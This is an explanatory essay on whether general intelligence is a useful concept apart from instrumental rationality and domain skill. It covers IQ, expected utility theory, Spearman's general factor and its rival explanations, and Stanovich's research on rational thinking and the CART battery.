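# Whether general intelligence is a useful concept, apart from instrumental rationality and skill in particular domains

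## What are intelligence, rationality and skill, and when is such a concept useful?

General intelligence is the idea that one broad capacity lies behind good performance on many different mental tasks. Psychologists have argued about it for more than a century, and computer scientists now use the term for machines that can handle many kinds of work. A much-quoted definition comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement signed by 52 intelligence researchers and published in the Wall Street Journal. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience.

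In everyday speech, people use the word "intelligent" more loosely, for someone who gets high marks on mental tests, runs her life sensibly, or is superb at chess. These are different properties, and a person can have one without the others. A mathematician might prove theorems for a living and come near the top on every reasoning test she sits, yet lose most of her savings at roulette and accept the first salary anyone offers her because she cannot negotiate. Whether she counts as intelligent depends on which property the speaker means.

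### Cognitive ability

Cognitive ability means how well someone does on mental tests, which vary widely. The psychologists Kovacs and Conway (2019) mention reasoning about abstract figures, memorising digits, finding synonyms, composing figures from pieces and picking out shapes at speed. IQ combines the results into one number that places a person relative to other people. The average is 100, and about 3% of Americans score above 130. Unlike a weight in kilograms, an IQ is therefore a standing in a group rather than an amount of some substance.

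Test scores also reflect what people can do when they try. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) includes this in its definition of intelligence as a maximal capacity, which highly intelligent people may not bother to use day to day. The mathematician's scores measure her best performance in an exam room, not how she behaves in a casino.

### Instrumental rationality

Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one believes. The usual way to make this exact is expected utility theory. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. For each available action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total:

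EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome worth 5 to her whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she gets soaked if it rains (worth 0) and walks dry with free hands if it doesn't (worth 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

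Now suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 to her. She still likes the dry, unencumbered walk best and the soaking least. But leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the right choice is now to leave it. The utilities must therefore represent how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order. Doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, changes no decision, so the scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

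The same calculation applies to the mathematician. Suppose keeping her savings is worth 6 to her, doubling them 10 and losing them 0. A bet on red at a single-zero roulette wheel wins 18 times in 37, so staking everything has an expected utility of about 4.9. That is less than 6, so by her own preferences she should not have bet.

An agent can maximise expected utility without having such numbers in her head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, they maximise expected utility for some set of utilities. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no odds could balance it. And mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse her preference between them. Meeting these conditions is one precise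 version of what later sections call coherence, the degree to which an agent's choices can be read as the pursuit of one stable set of goals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but discusses four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and people who reasonably dislike risk more than the formula permits. None of these challenges changes the conclusion about the mathematician.

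### Accurate beliefs and good goals are something else

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. The aim is accuracy, though misleading evidence can leave a careful thinker with a false belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives two cases that distinguish instrumental rationality from having true beliefs. In the first, a driver wants to reach Memphis, wrongly believes that Interstate 95 North goes there, and stays on it. Given that belief, his choice of means fits his end. In the second, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, a guest in a burning hotel wants to live and knows that the open window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. His relevant beliefs are all true, so his failure is purely instrumental.

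Philosophers disagree about whether goals themselves can be contrary to reason. A madman who wants a nuclear war and knows which button starts one is instrumentally coherent when he presses it. Some philosophers hold that he still has no reason to press it, because reasons depend on what is actually valuable. But David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Decision theory doesn't settle this dispute, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values and beliefs are appropriate.

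So someone watching the mathematician gamble could not tell whether she was making an error, or which kind. She may think that red is "due" after five blacks, in which case her beliefs are at fault, and the bet may follow sensibly from them. She may know the odds and want a house far more than an evening's excitement, but bet anyway, which is an instrumental failure like the hotel guest's. Or she may prefer the excitement to the house, in which case she has made neither kind of error.

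Keith Stanovich coined the term "dysrationalia", on the model of "dyslexia", for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence, as he explains in *Rational and Irrational Thought* in Scientific American. How common dysrationalia is, and how far a high test score makes it less likely, are empirical questions.

### Skill, and the difference between learning and doing

Domain skill is competence at one kind of task, such as chess, surgery or negotiation, and people usually build it through practice. A skill can improve enormously and still be very narrow. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study of two college students who practised repeating strings of digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven. After about 250 hours the students could repeat 68 and 82, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours.

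Practice at memorizing digits seems to produce little transfer, meaning improvement on other tasks. In a later experiment that Gignac and Szodorai cite, training on digits did not even improve memory for letters, and people who trained with digits on a screen got no better at remembering digits read aloud.

A score on a task can reflect both what someone can do now and how readily she learns. Suppose two people play chess equally well, one after a month of lessons and the other after ten years. Their skill is the same, but most people would say that the first has a greater ability to learn. Skill can also exist without any ability to learn, as in a pocket calculator, which does long division better than any person.

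Many definitions of intelligence emphasize learning. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) quote one from 1937 that equates intelligence with the ability to solve new problems, and Gignac and Szodorai likewise require the goal to be novel. The computer scientist François Chollet went further in 2019 and defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai think this is too narrow, because learning is only one of the many abilities that psychologists measure. Vocabulary and reaction-time tests, for example, do not require people to learn anything during the test.

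They still agree with Chollet on the practical point that practising for a test spoils it as a measure of intelligence. A law graduate who passes the bar exam after months of study has shown achievement, but we can't tell from her pass mark alone how quickly she would pick up accounting. The same worry applies to an AI system whose developers trained it on the test material.

"She cannot negotiate" is ambiguous in this way. The mathematician may never have tried to negotiate, in which case two weeks of coaching might fix the problem, or she may have tried for years and still be bad at it. Her next salary negotiation would go badly in either case, but the two cases should lead to quite different forecasts of how well she will negotiate in five years.

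Some writers define intelligence and rationality so broadly that the two merge. In *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?*, Wei Dai compared two definitions from the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. The wiki defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently in a wide range of domains, and instrumental rationality as the art of choosing and carrying out actions that steer the future towards outcomes one prefers. He noted that these look like the same concept, yet people readily separate the two when they talk about humans. One commenter compared intelligence to the power of a car's engine and rationality to driving so as to arrive efficiently and alive. The analogy fits the mathematician reasonably well, but it assumes that intelligence and rationality are separate parts of a mind, which may be true only of humans.

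### What a correlation is

Whether these properties go together is a question about correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements vary together across a group. At 1, a person's standing on one measurement determines their standing on the other. At 0, knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. If the correlation is negative, people high on one tend to be low on the other.

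Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, a moderate value that is easy to overinterpret. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that someone above average on one test has a two-in-three chance of being above average on the other. The chance is 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and 86% at 0.9, compared with 50% if the scores were uncorrelated. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, which is 25% for a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 is a real tendency with many exceptions, so a single exception, such as a brilliant mathematician who is poor, does not refute it.

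A correlation describes a group, not a single person. It usually shrinks when the people in the group have similar scores. Among professional mathematicians, nearly all of whom score high, the remaining differences in test scores will predict other things less well. A correlation also depends on how people score relative to each other, not on how high the scores are. If everybody improved by ten points on one test, the correlations wouldn't change. Nor does a correlation explain why the two measurements vary together.

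### Three tests of whether the concept is useful

Someone who already has the concepts of chess skill, negotiating skill and instrumental rationality may wonder what the concept of general intelligence adds. It could be useful in three ways, and it could be useful in some of these ways but not others.

The weakest requirement is covariation: among the people (or animals, or machines) being compared, those who do better on one task should tend to do better on others. If good spellers were no better than anyone else at arithmetic or map-reading, a general concept would have nothing to summarise. Covariation is a property of a population, so it may hold among humans but not among machines, or the reverse.

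To be useful for prediction, a general score from one set of tasks should help forecast performance on tasks that nobody has yet tried. Covariation within a set of tests does not guarantee this, because the tests may resemble one another and have little in common with the job at hand. Schools and employers care mostly about prediction. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if IQ is only a convenient total of separate abilities, then predictive value is the main reason to prefer one way of adding them up to another.

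The most demanding requirement is a common cause, something that would change performance on all the tasks at once if it were raised or lowered. A computer's clock speed is roughly like this, because raising it makes most programs run faster, including unrelated ones.

A concept can summarize traits that correlate, and help predict outcomes, even if the traits have no common cause. Kovacs and Conway compare general intelligence to socioeconomic status, an index made from income, education and social position. These correlate, and the index is useful, but nobody has a high income *because of* her high socioeconomic status, since the index is the result of its parts. Van der Maas and colleagues make the same point with the Dow Jones average, which does not cause economic growth, and with health, which has no location in the body and no gene of its own.

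Scores on different tasks can all correlate with one another even if no single trait affects all of them. Suppose that concentration, vocabulary and spatial imagination vary independently and by equal amounts across people, and that a score on any task is the sum of the two traits it draws on. Reading a dense text takes concentration and vocabulary, assembling furniture from written instructions takes vocabulary and spatial imagination, and redrawing a complicated figure from memory takes spatial imagination and concentration. Each pair of tasks shares one trait, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about what psychologists find between real tests.

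The total score in this model can also predict performance on a new task. Stitching a wound might take concentration and steady hands, where steadiness varies independently of the three traits in the model. The total would correlate with stitching performance at about 0.41, even though the total is only a sum. For a task that draws on none of the three traits, say tuning a violin by ear, the correlation would be zero. A drug that sharpened concentration would help with the text, the figure and the stitching, but not with the furniture.

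The model doesn't establish that human minds work this way. What we can infer from human test scores, including the general factor that statisticians extract from them, is a separate question. But the model does distinguish two uses of the concept. An index of intelligence can help someone pick good trainees even if they don't know what causes the scores. The claim that raising intelligence would improve every ability together requires a common cause, and some arguments about advanced AI depend on a claim of that kind.

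Evidence for such a cause is also harder to get than it seems. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a hidden variable that causes the differences between people's scores may not be at work inside any one of them. Comparing people cannot settle whether it is, however many take part. Researchers would have to track individuals over time, or intervene to change them, and see whether each person's performances on unrelated tasks move together.

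## What does the general factor in human test scores show?

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at rotating shapes in their heads, and at nearly every other mental task psychologists have set. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold because the correlations between the tests are all positive. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of studies that found it and think it may be the most replicated result in psychology. Researchers still disagree about what produces it, and so about whether general intelligence causes good performance or only summarises it.

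### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to observe the pattern. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared 33 boys at a preparatory school on their exam results in four subjects, their musical talent, and how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He adjusted the exam rankings for age. For pitch he used only the 22 boys who took music lessons, because practice sharpens the ear. These are the correlations he observed:

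| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

They are all positive, with an average of 0.61. Spearman was more struck by the fact that the numbers shrink, with hardly an exception, as you read to the right or downwards. A single underlying trait would produce such an order. Suppose that each subject depends partly on one general trait and partly on something peculiar to that subject. If subject i correlates with the general trait at a_i, then two subjects i and j correlate with each other at

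r_ij = a_i × a_j

The ratio between any two columns should then be constant. Dividing the classics column by the French column gives 1.16 for English, 1.04 for maths, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music, which is fairly close to constant given how few boys were tested.

Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all depend on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He conceded a lot by allowing for a group of functions, which might behave quite differently from a single one.

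Some of his other claims went beyond what his data could support. He argued that whatever the school subjects have in common is identical to whatever the senses have in common, with a correlation of exactly 1. To reach that figure, he had to correct for measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by a number that gets smaller as the measurements get less reliable. His formula gave 1.01 for 24 village children and 1.04 for the preparatory school, although no real correlation can be above 1. He averaged these with the results of a second method to get 1.00.

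### Extracting a general factor

Psychologists now usually start from the table of correlations and compute a general factor, or g, from it. Take four tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of how spread out the scores are), which makes the total variance 4. Then look for the weighted sum of the four tests that spreads people out the most, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at one half each. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the table:

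λ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

Suppose four tests each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5. The first principal component then has a variance of 1 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.5, where the 1 is a test's own variance and the rest comes from its correlations with the other three tests. This component accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%. The three remaining components account for 12.5% each.

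The figure of 62.5% somewhat overstates how much the tests have in common. The first component would account for 25% of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated, and it includes some of the variance specific to each test. Factor analysis in the strict sense is meant to model only the shared variance. Here it gives a factor whose correlation with each test, a, satisfies a × a = 0.5, so a is about 0.71 and the factor accounts for half the variance of each test. The two methods converge as the number of tests grows. With twenty tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 52.5% of the variance.

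Kovacs and Conway cite two estimates that g usually accounts for 40% or 50% of the variance in real sets of varied tests given to large samples. That is a large share for one factor, but other things account for half or more of the variance.

When all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis can always extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. This is a mathematical certainty, so finding a general factor in such data is not a further discovery. Kovacs and Conway therefore treat g as a restatement of the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations that they think needs explaining.

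### Broad and narrow abilities

One factor is not enough to describe the scores. Spearman noticed this himself when he compared very similar subjects. The boys' marks in Latin translation and Latin grammar shared something that their marks in French did not, even after he allowed for the general factor. Likewise, vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation.

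In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed describing people by several independent "primary mental abilities" instead of g. But these abilities turned out to correlate with one another, so researchers brought g back to explain the correlations. The usual compromise is a hierarchy. The best-known version, which John Carroll published in 1993, has many narrow abilities at the bottom, a handful of broad ones above them, and g at the top. The broad abilities in current versions include fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on learned knowledge), crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge), visual-spatial ability, speed, and retrieval from memory.

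Fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities in this hierarchy, correlates with g at between 0.93 and 0.99 in most of the studies that Kovacs and Conway review, and in a few the two are statistically identical. So g might be close to a single broad ability that happens to matter for most tests. A model that omits g and simply lets the broad abilities correlate also usually fits the data equally well. That model leaves the correlations unexplained, but g explains them only if it corresponds to something real.

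### One common cause

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one thing that affects every mental test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include speed of processing, working memory (holding information in mind while using it), brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. All of these probably matter, but researchers have not agreed on a single cause, and the measured effects are modest. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the brain's white matter, its long-distance wiring, explains about 10% of the variation in g. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence among adults, which means the two share about 16% of their variation.

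The effects of brain injuries are evidence against the idea that people use the same general ability on every test. Damage to one area can ruin a person's spatial ability and leave her verbal ability intact, while damage to another area can do the reverse. If people solved both kinds of problem with one ability, damage that impaired their performance on one kind should also impair it on the other.

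One reply is that such injuries affect only the specific abilities lower down in the hierarchy. The other comes from Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, who denied that g is a mental process. He thought it reflected a property that a person's separate abilities share, such as the speed of mental operations. For example, one person's separate systems for words and shapes could both run faster than another person's. Injuries to one system would not refute Jensen's view. But researchers would still have to find the shared property, and speed seems to explain only part of g.

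### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman for decades, proposed a model in which test scores correlate without a common cause. The earlier example of reading a text, assembling furniture and redrawing a figure is a small version of it. Thomson started from the fact that if you throw a set of dice, then throw half of them again and leave the rest as they are, the totals before and after the second throw will correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because they have half their dice in common.

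To apply this to minds, suppose there are 1,000 small mental elements, which could be habits, bits of knowledge or properties of nerve cells. Each varies from person to person, independently of all the others and by the same amount. Any given test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of her values on those 500. A second test draws on another random 500, of which about 250 will also be in the first test. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test:

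r = 250 / 500 = 0.5

More generally, if two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, they should correlate at about √(p₁ × p₂). The overlap varies a little by chance, but with 1,000 elements nearly all the correlations will fall between 0.47 and 0.53. Four such tests give nearly the same table as before, with a first eigenvalue of about 2.5, so the first component explains about 62.5% of the variance. Yet no single element produces that component. With ten tests, only about one of the 1,000 elements would enter all ten, and it would make up 1/500 of each score.

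Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, had deliberately designed ten "tests" that depended on 145 dice, none of which counted towards more than five tests. The expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a similar set with a true general factor, so it would take more than a thousand people to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to represent a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's own criterion for a general factor. Spearman objected that the arrangement was contrived. Thomson agreed that it was not random, but said this was irrelevant because Spearman's criterion could not detect the difference. He did not claim to have disproved general ability, and said the mathematics left its existence an open question.

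More recent statistical work supports his view. *Measuring mental capacity*, which fits both models to test scores, finds them statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about the brain. A notebook page, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests looking beyond correlations to the geometry of the scores, which might still distinguish the models. Without noise, people's scores would all lie along a line if one factor produced them, but could lie anywhere if there were more elements than tests. The page offers this only as an idea for someone to work out.

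Critics have also raised factual problems with this explanation, three of which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues list in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. First, a narrow test should draw on few elements, yet some very narrow tests are closely related to g. Second, repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. Third, if every test drew on elements from all over the brain, an injury should impair everything a little, but some injuries have very specific effects. Such injuries are also a problem for the idea of a single general ability.

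Tredoux makes a more basic objection in a comment on the old dispute. He argues that elements that can contribute to any test are already pieces of general ability, so Thomson assumed what he set out to explain and replaced one g with many small ones. The objection has some merit. In the example with 1,000 elements, the total of all the elements correlates with each test at 0.71, the same correlation the general factor had in the previous calculation. Thomson's model therefore does contain a quantity that behaves like g statistically, but that quantity, like socioeconomic status, is only an index of its parts.

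### Abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model the elements have no effect on one another. Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop, which they call mutualism. For example, a better memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make her memory more efficient. The researchers compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clear water also tended to have more fish and plants, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would look for the explanation in how water, fish and plants affect each other.

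They borrowed their equation from ecology, where similar ones describe populations of animals:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i, summed over all j other than i

Here x_i is the current level of mental process i, and a_i sets how fast it grows. K_i is the limit that biological resources would set on the process if it developed alone. M_ij is how much process j helps process i. Without help from the others, each process grows quickly at first and then levels off at K_i.

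van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. When the limits were independent and the processes did not help each other, the correlations were close to zero. When the limits correlated at 0.5 but there was still no help, as if one resource lay behind them all, the final levels also correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them. Then the researchers made the limits independent again and set every M_ij to 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted again.

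The equation shows why such weak help has a large effect. Growth stops when the level of each process equals its own limit plus 0.05 times the sum of the other fifteen levels. The average limit in the simulation was 3, so the average final level is 12, since 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. Three-quarters of a typical ability therefore comes from the other processes, and a high limit on any one process raises all the others. Two people can have the same high total for different reasons, one because of exceptionally high limits on memory and the other because of high limits on language.

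The model also accounts for a 1949 study's finding of essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at eighteen, because the starting levels in the model have no effect on the final ones. If the processes help neighbouring processes more than distant ones, the simulated scores also form a hierarchy with broad abilities in the middle.

But the choice of 0.05 matters a lot. Solving the same equation with 0.03 gives correlations of only about 0.14, and at about 0.067 the abilities grow without limit. The researchers found that the result still holds if some links are weaker than others, or even negative, as long as the average stays at 0.05. Their simulations show that mutual help could produce the positive manifold, but they do not measure how much real abilities help each other.

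### Overlapping processes

Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap theory, is closer to Thomson's, but they identify some of the elements as executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. People need these processes for verbal, numerical and spatial problems. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, say that each test draws on several of them and on others specific to its subject matter. All sorts of tests draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, which makes the correlations positive. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain, tests of the same ability also share specific processes, which is why they cluster.

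Much of the evidence comes from research on working memory. In a simple memory test, people repeat a list of words. In the reading span test, they read sentences aloud and remember the last word of each, so they must hold on to the words while attending to something else. Whether the material is verbal or spatial affects scores a lot on simple memory tests, but much less on tests like reading span. About two-thirds of what tests like reading span have in common extends across both kinds of material. The extra demand on attention seems to explain the difference.

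The theory also fits the finding that a person's slowest reaction times are almost twice as closely related to g as their fastest ones. Most people can respond quickly when they are paying attention, so they may differ in how often their attention lapses. g also accounts for less of the variation among people with high scores than among those with low scores. This may be because weak executive processes hold people back on every kind of problem, while people whose executive processes are strong enough are limited by more specific abilities.

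Tests of executive processes often correlate weakly with each other, so there does not seem to be a single executive process behind them. This is the main reason Kovacs and Conway do not regard their theory as another common-cause theory. Still, a few processes that affect performance on nearly every test are much closer to a common cause than Thomson's thousand elements were.

### Differences between people and the abilities of a species

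All four explanations are about why people *differ*. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike. She could still reason, remember and learn, but she would have no g, because g describes differences between people and there would be nobody to compare her with. Similarly, if everyone on a planet had identical minds, they might all be able to learn physics, cook and build bridges, but a psychologist could not extract a general factor from their scores.

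A general factor can also appear in the scores of animals that have no general problem-solving ability. Suppose that the mice in a colony have separate, specialised systems for finding food, recognising smells and remembering routes, and cannot solve other kinds of problem. If some of the mice carry parasites that make them sluggish at everything, those mice will tend to do worse on every test, and the colony's scores will form a positive manifold with a general factor.

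Correlations between test scores are also hard to interpret in research on how intelligence evolved. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, roughly the idea that species whose young learn a lot from others become better at learning in general. Some replies objected that positive correlations across all tasks are not evidence of domain-general intelligence, and that the article treated several notions of general intelligence as one. Comparing individuals within a species, or the average scores of different species, can show whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. As with people, neither comparison shows whether a single animal uses the same ability for all the tasks. To investigate that, researchers could check, for instance, whether an animal can still solve one kind of problem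 when something interferes with its ability to solve another.

When people say that humans have general intelligence and ants do not, they usually mean the broad capacity to solve new problems. We may learn rather little about that capacity from human g, because nearly everyone who takes the tests has it.

### How useful is human g?

The general factor, g, summarizes very well how test scores vary together. Scores on many kinds of test correlate positively in many populations, a pattern called the positive manifold, and the correlations are strong enough that one number captures nearly half of the variation. The exact share depends on who takes the tests.

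The general factor, g, also predicts scores on new mental tests, whichever explanation is right. People's total scores on the four tests that correlate at 0.5 will correlate at 0.63 with any fifth test that correlates at 0.5 with each of the four. How well g predicts performance in a job or at chess is a separate empirical question.

The evidence for a common cause is much weaker, and the four explanations imply different results from improving one part of a person's mind. If there is a single cause and a treatment raises it, every score should rise. In Thomson's model, improving one element would slightly raise scores on the tests that use it and would not change the others. If abilities help each other grow, improving one during childhood should also improve the others, but by less. In the simulation with sixteen processes, raising the limit on one process raises each of the others by a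 sixth as much as it raises that one. Under process overlap theory, better executive attention should help with almost every test, while a better vocabulary should help mostly with verbal tests.

The rise in average test scores over the twentieth century provides a rough test of whether g is a single common cause of those scores. According to Kovacs and Conway, people gained as much as 15 IQ points per generation on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A rise in a common cause should have lifted vocabulary and arithmetic scores too, since they also correlate with g. Some defenders of g reply that the gains were not in g, though other researchers dispute this. If the defenders are right, people became far better at one of the standard tests of general intelligence without becoming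 more intelligent in general.

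## How much of rational thinking do intelligence tests capture?

Keith Stanovich, who coined the word "dysrationalia", thinks IQ tests leave out a good deal of thinking, in addition to what critics usually say is missing, such as empathy, motivation and social skill. Stanovich and West point out that the questions on standard IQ tests are nothing like decisions. People taking the tests don't have to judge a risk, give up on a bad investment or weigh evidence against their own opinions.

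This omission might not matter. A vocabulary test includes no shape-rotation problems, yet scores on it help predict who can solve them. Similarly, if people with high IQs also made the best decisions, an IQ test would be a decent test of rationality even if it included no decision problems. So the dispute is about how strongly IQ and rationality scores correlate, and whether the part of rationality that IQ doesn't predict is important.

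### Three test items

The best-known item comes from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 pence. Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The arithmetic is easy, but Frederick found that many students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got the question wrong.

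Another item, which Stanovich and West use, is about a virus that infects one person in 1,000. The test for the virus detects every real infection, but it also comes back positive for 5% of the people who are not infected. Someone picked at random tests positive. How likely is she to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. But among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones (5% of 999), so the probability is

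1 / (1 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. People who say 95% have ignored the base rate, meaning how common the virus was to begin with.

The next item tests whether people can ignore money they have already lost. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) describes a shopper who has paid $100 in instalments towards a $200 gold ring and can't get a refund. A new shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. Should she keep paying at the first shop or buy from the new one? She has lost the first $100 either way, so she should buy the ring for $90 instead of paying another $100, even though switching feels like wasting the money she has already paid.

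People can get such items wrong for different reasons. Anyone who checks the price of the bat will notice the mistake, but checking won't help much with the virus problem if you have never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result. Stanovich and West therefore count some kinds of knowledge as part of rationality, and beliefs such as those of astrology as obstacles to it.

### Being able to think again, and bothering to

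Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, you solve the bat-and-ball problem by overriding the automatic answer and working out a better one. Stanovich separates the *capacity* to do this from the *disposition* to do it. Someone may be very good at slow thinking but rarely notice when she needs it.

IQ tests measure the capacity to reason carefully much better than the tendency to do so. People who take one know they are supposed to think hard, and the reasoning questions don't usually have a tempting wrong answer. In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves when a tempting answer is wrong.

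Some of the best evidence for the distinction between intelligence and rational thinking comes from research on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak, concludes that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% said the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% said Germany should ban it. Students with above-median cognitive ability showed as large a bias as the rest.

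The researchers also looked at 15 opinions that people's circumstances biased. Smokers, for example, were less willing to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The group with higher cognitive ability was no less biased on any of the 15.

The result changes when researchers tell people to set their opinions aside, assume that the premises are true, and judge only the logic. People with higher cognitive ability then do better. For example, if everything people smoke is good for their health, and people smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are good for their health, even though that conclusion is false. As Stanovich's distinction predicts, intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when told to, but apparently no more likely to think of doing so themselves.

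Most of these studies used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and splitting them into two halves is an imprecise method, so the studies could have missed a weak relationship. But several of the correlations were zero rather than small, which is unusual in a field where nearly everything correlates with g.

A 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues also complicates the idea that people reach right answers by overriding wrong ones. In the study, people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give the right answer straight away. A person with enough practice at probability may no longer find the wrong answer tempting.

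### The rationality battery

Stanovich, West and Toplak designed a rationality test as a counterpart to the IQ test and published it in *The Rationality Quotient* in 2016. Their test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), has 20 subtests. Some test reasoning about probability and science. Others test whether people resist a tempting first answer, or whether irrelevant details sway them. The CART also covers financial knowledge and "contaminated mindware", the book's term for beliefs that get in the way of good thinking, such as superstitions.

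A sample of 372 people took a shorter version of the test. It has 11 of the 20 subtests and takes most people less than two hours, according to *Associations among the Subtests*, the book's chapter on it. Scores on the short and full versions correlate at 0.97, according to a reader's summary of the book, *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017). Some of that correlation is automatic because the short version is part of the full one.

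The book's most awkward result is that the full CART correlated at 0.695 with a brief test of cognitive ability, made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017) focused on this result in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*. Squaring 0.695 gives 0.48, so a short verbal test accounted for nearly half the variance in a battery that was supposed to measure what intelligence tests miss. Ritchie expected a fuller IQ test to account for even more. He also criticised the authors for declining to check whether the CART predicts anything that IQ does not. Without that check, the CART may be measuring an ability that IQ tests already measure.

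Yet Stanovich and West had earlier reported correlations of only about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and individual tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Both figures can be right, because adding up many tests raises the correlation. Suppose that 20 subtests each correlate with IQ at 0.3 and with one another at 0.2. Their total will correlate with IQ at

(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.61

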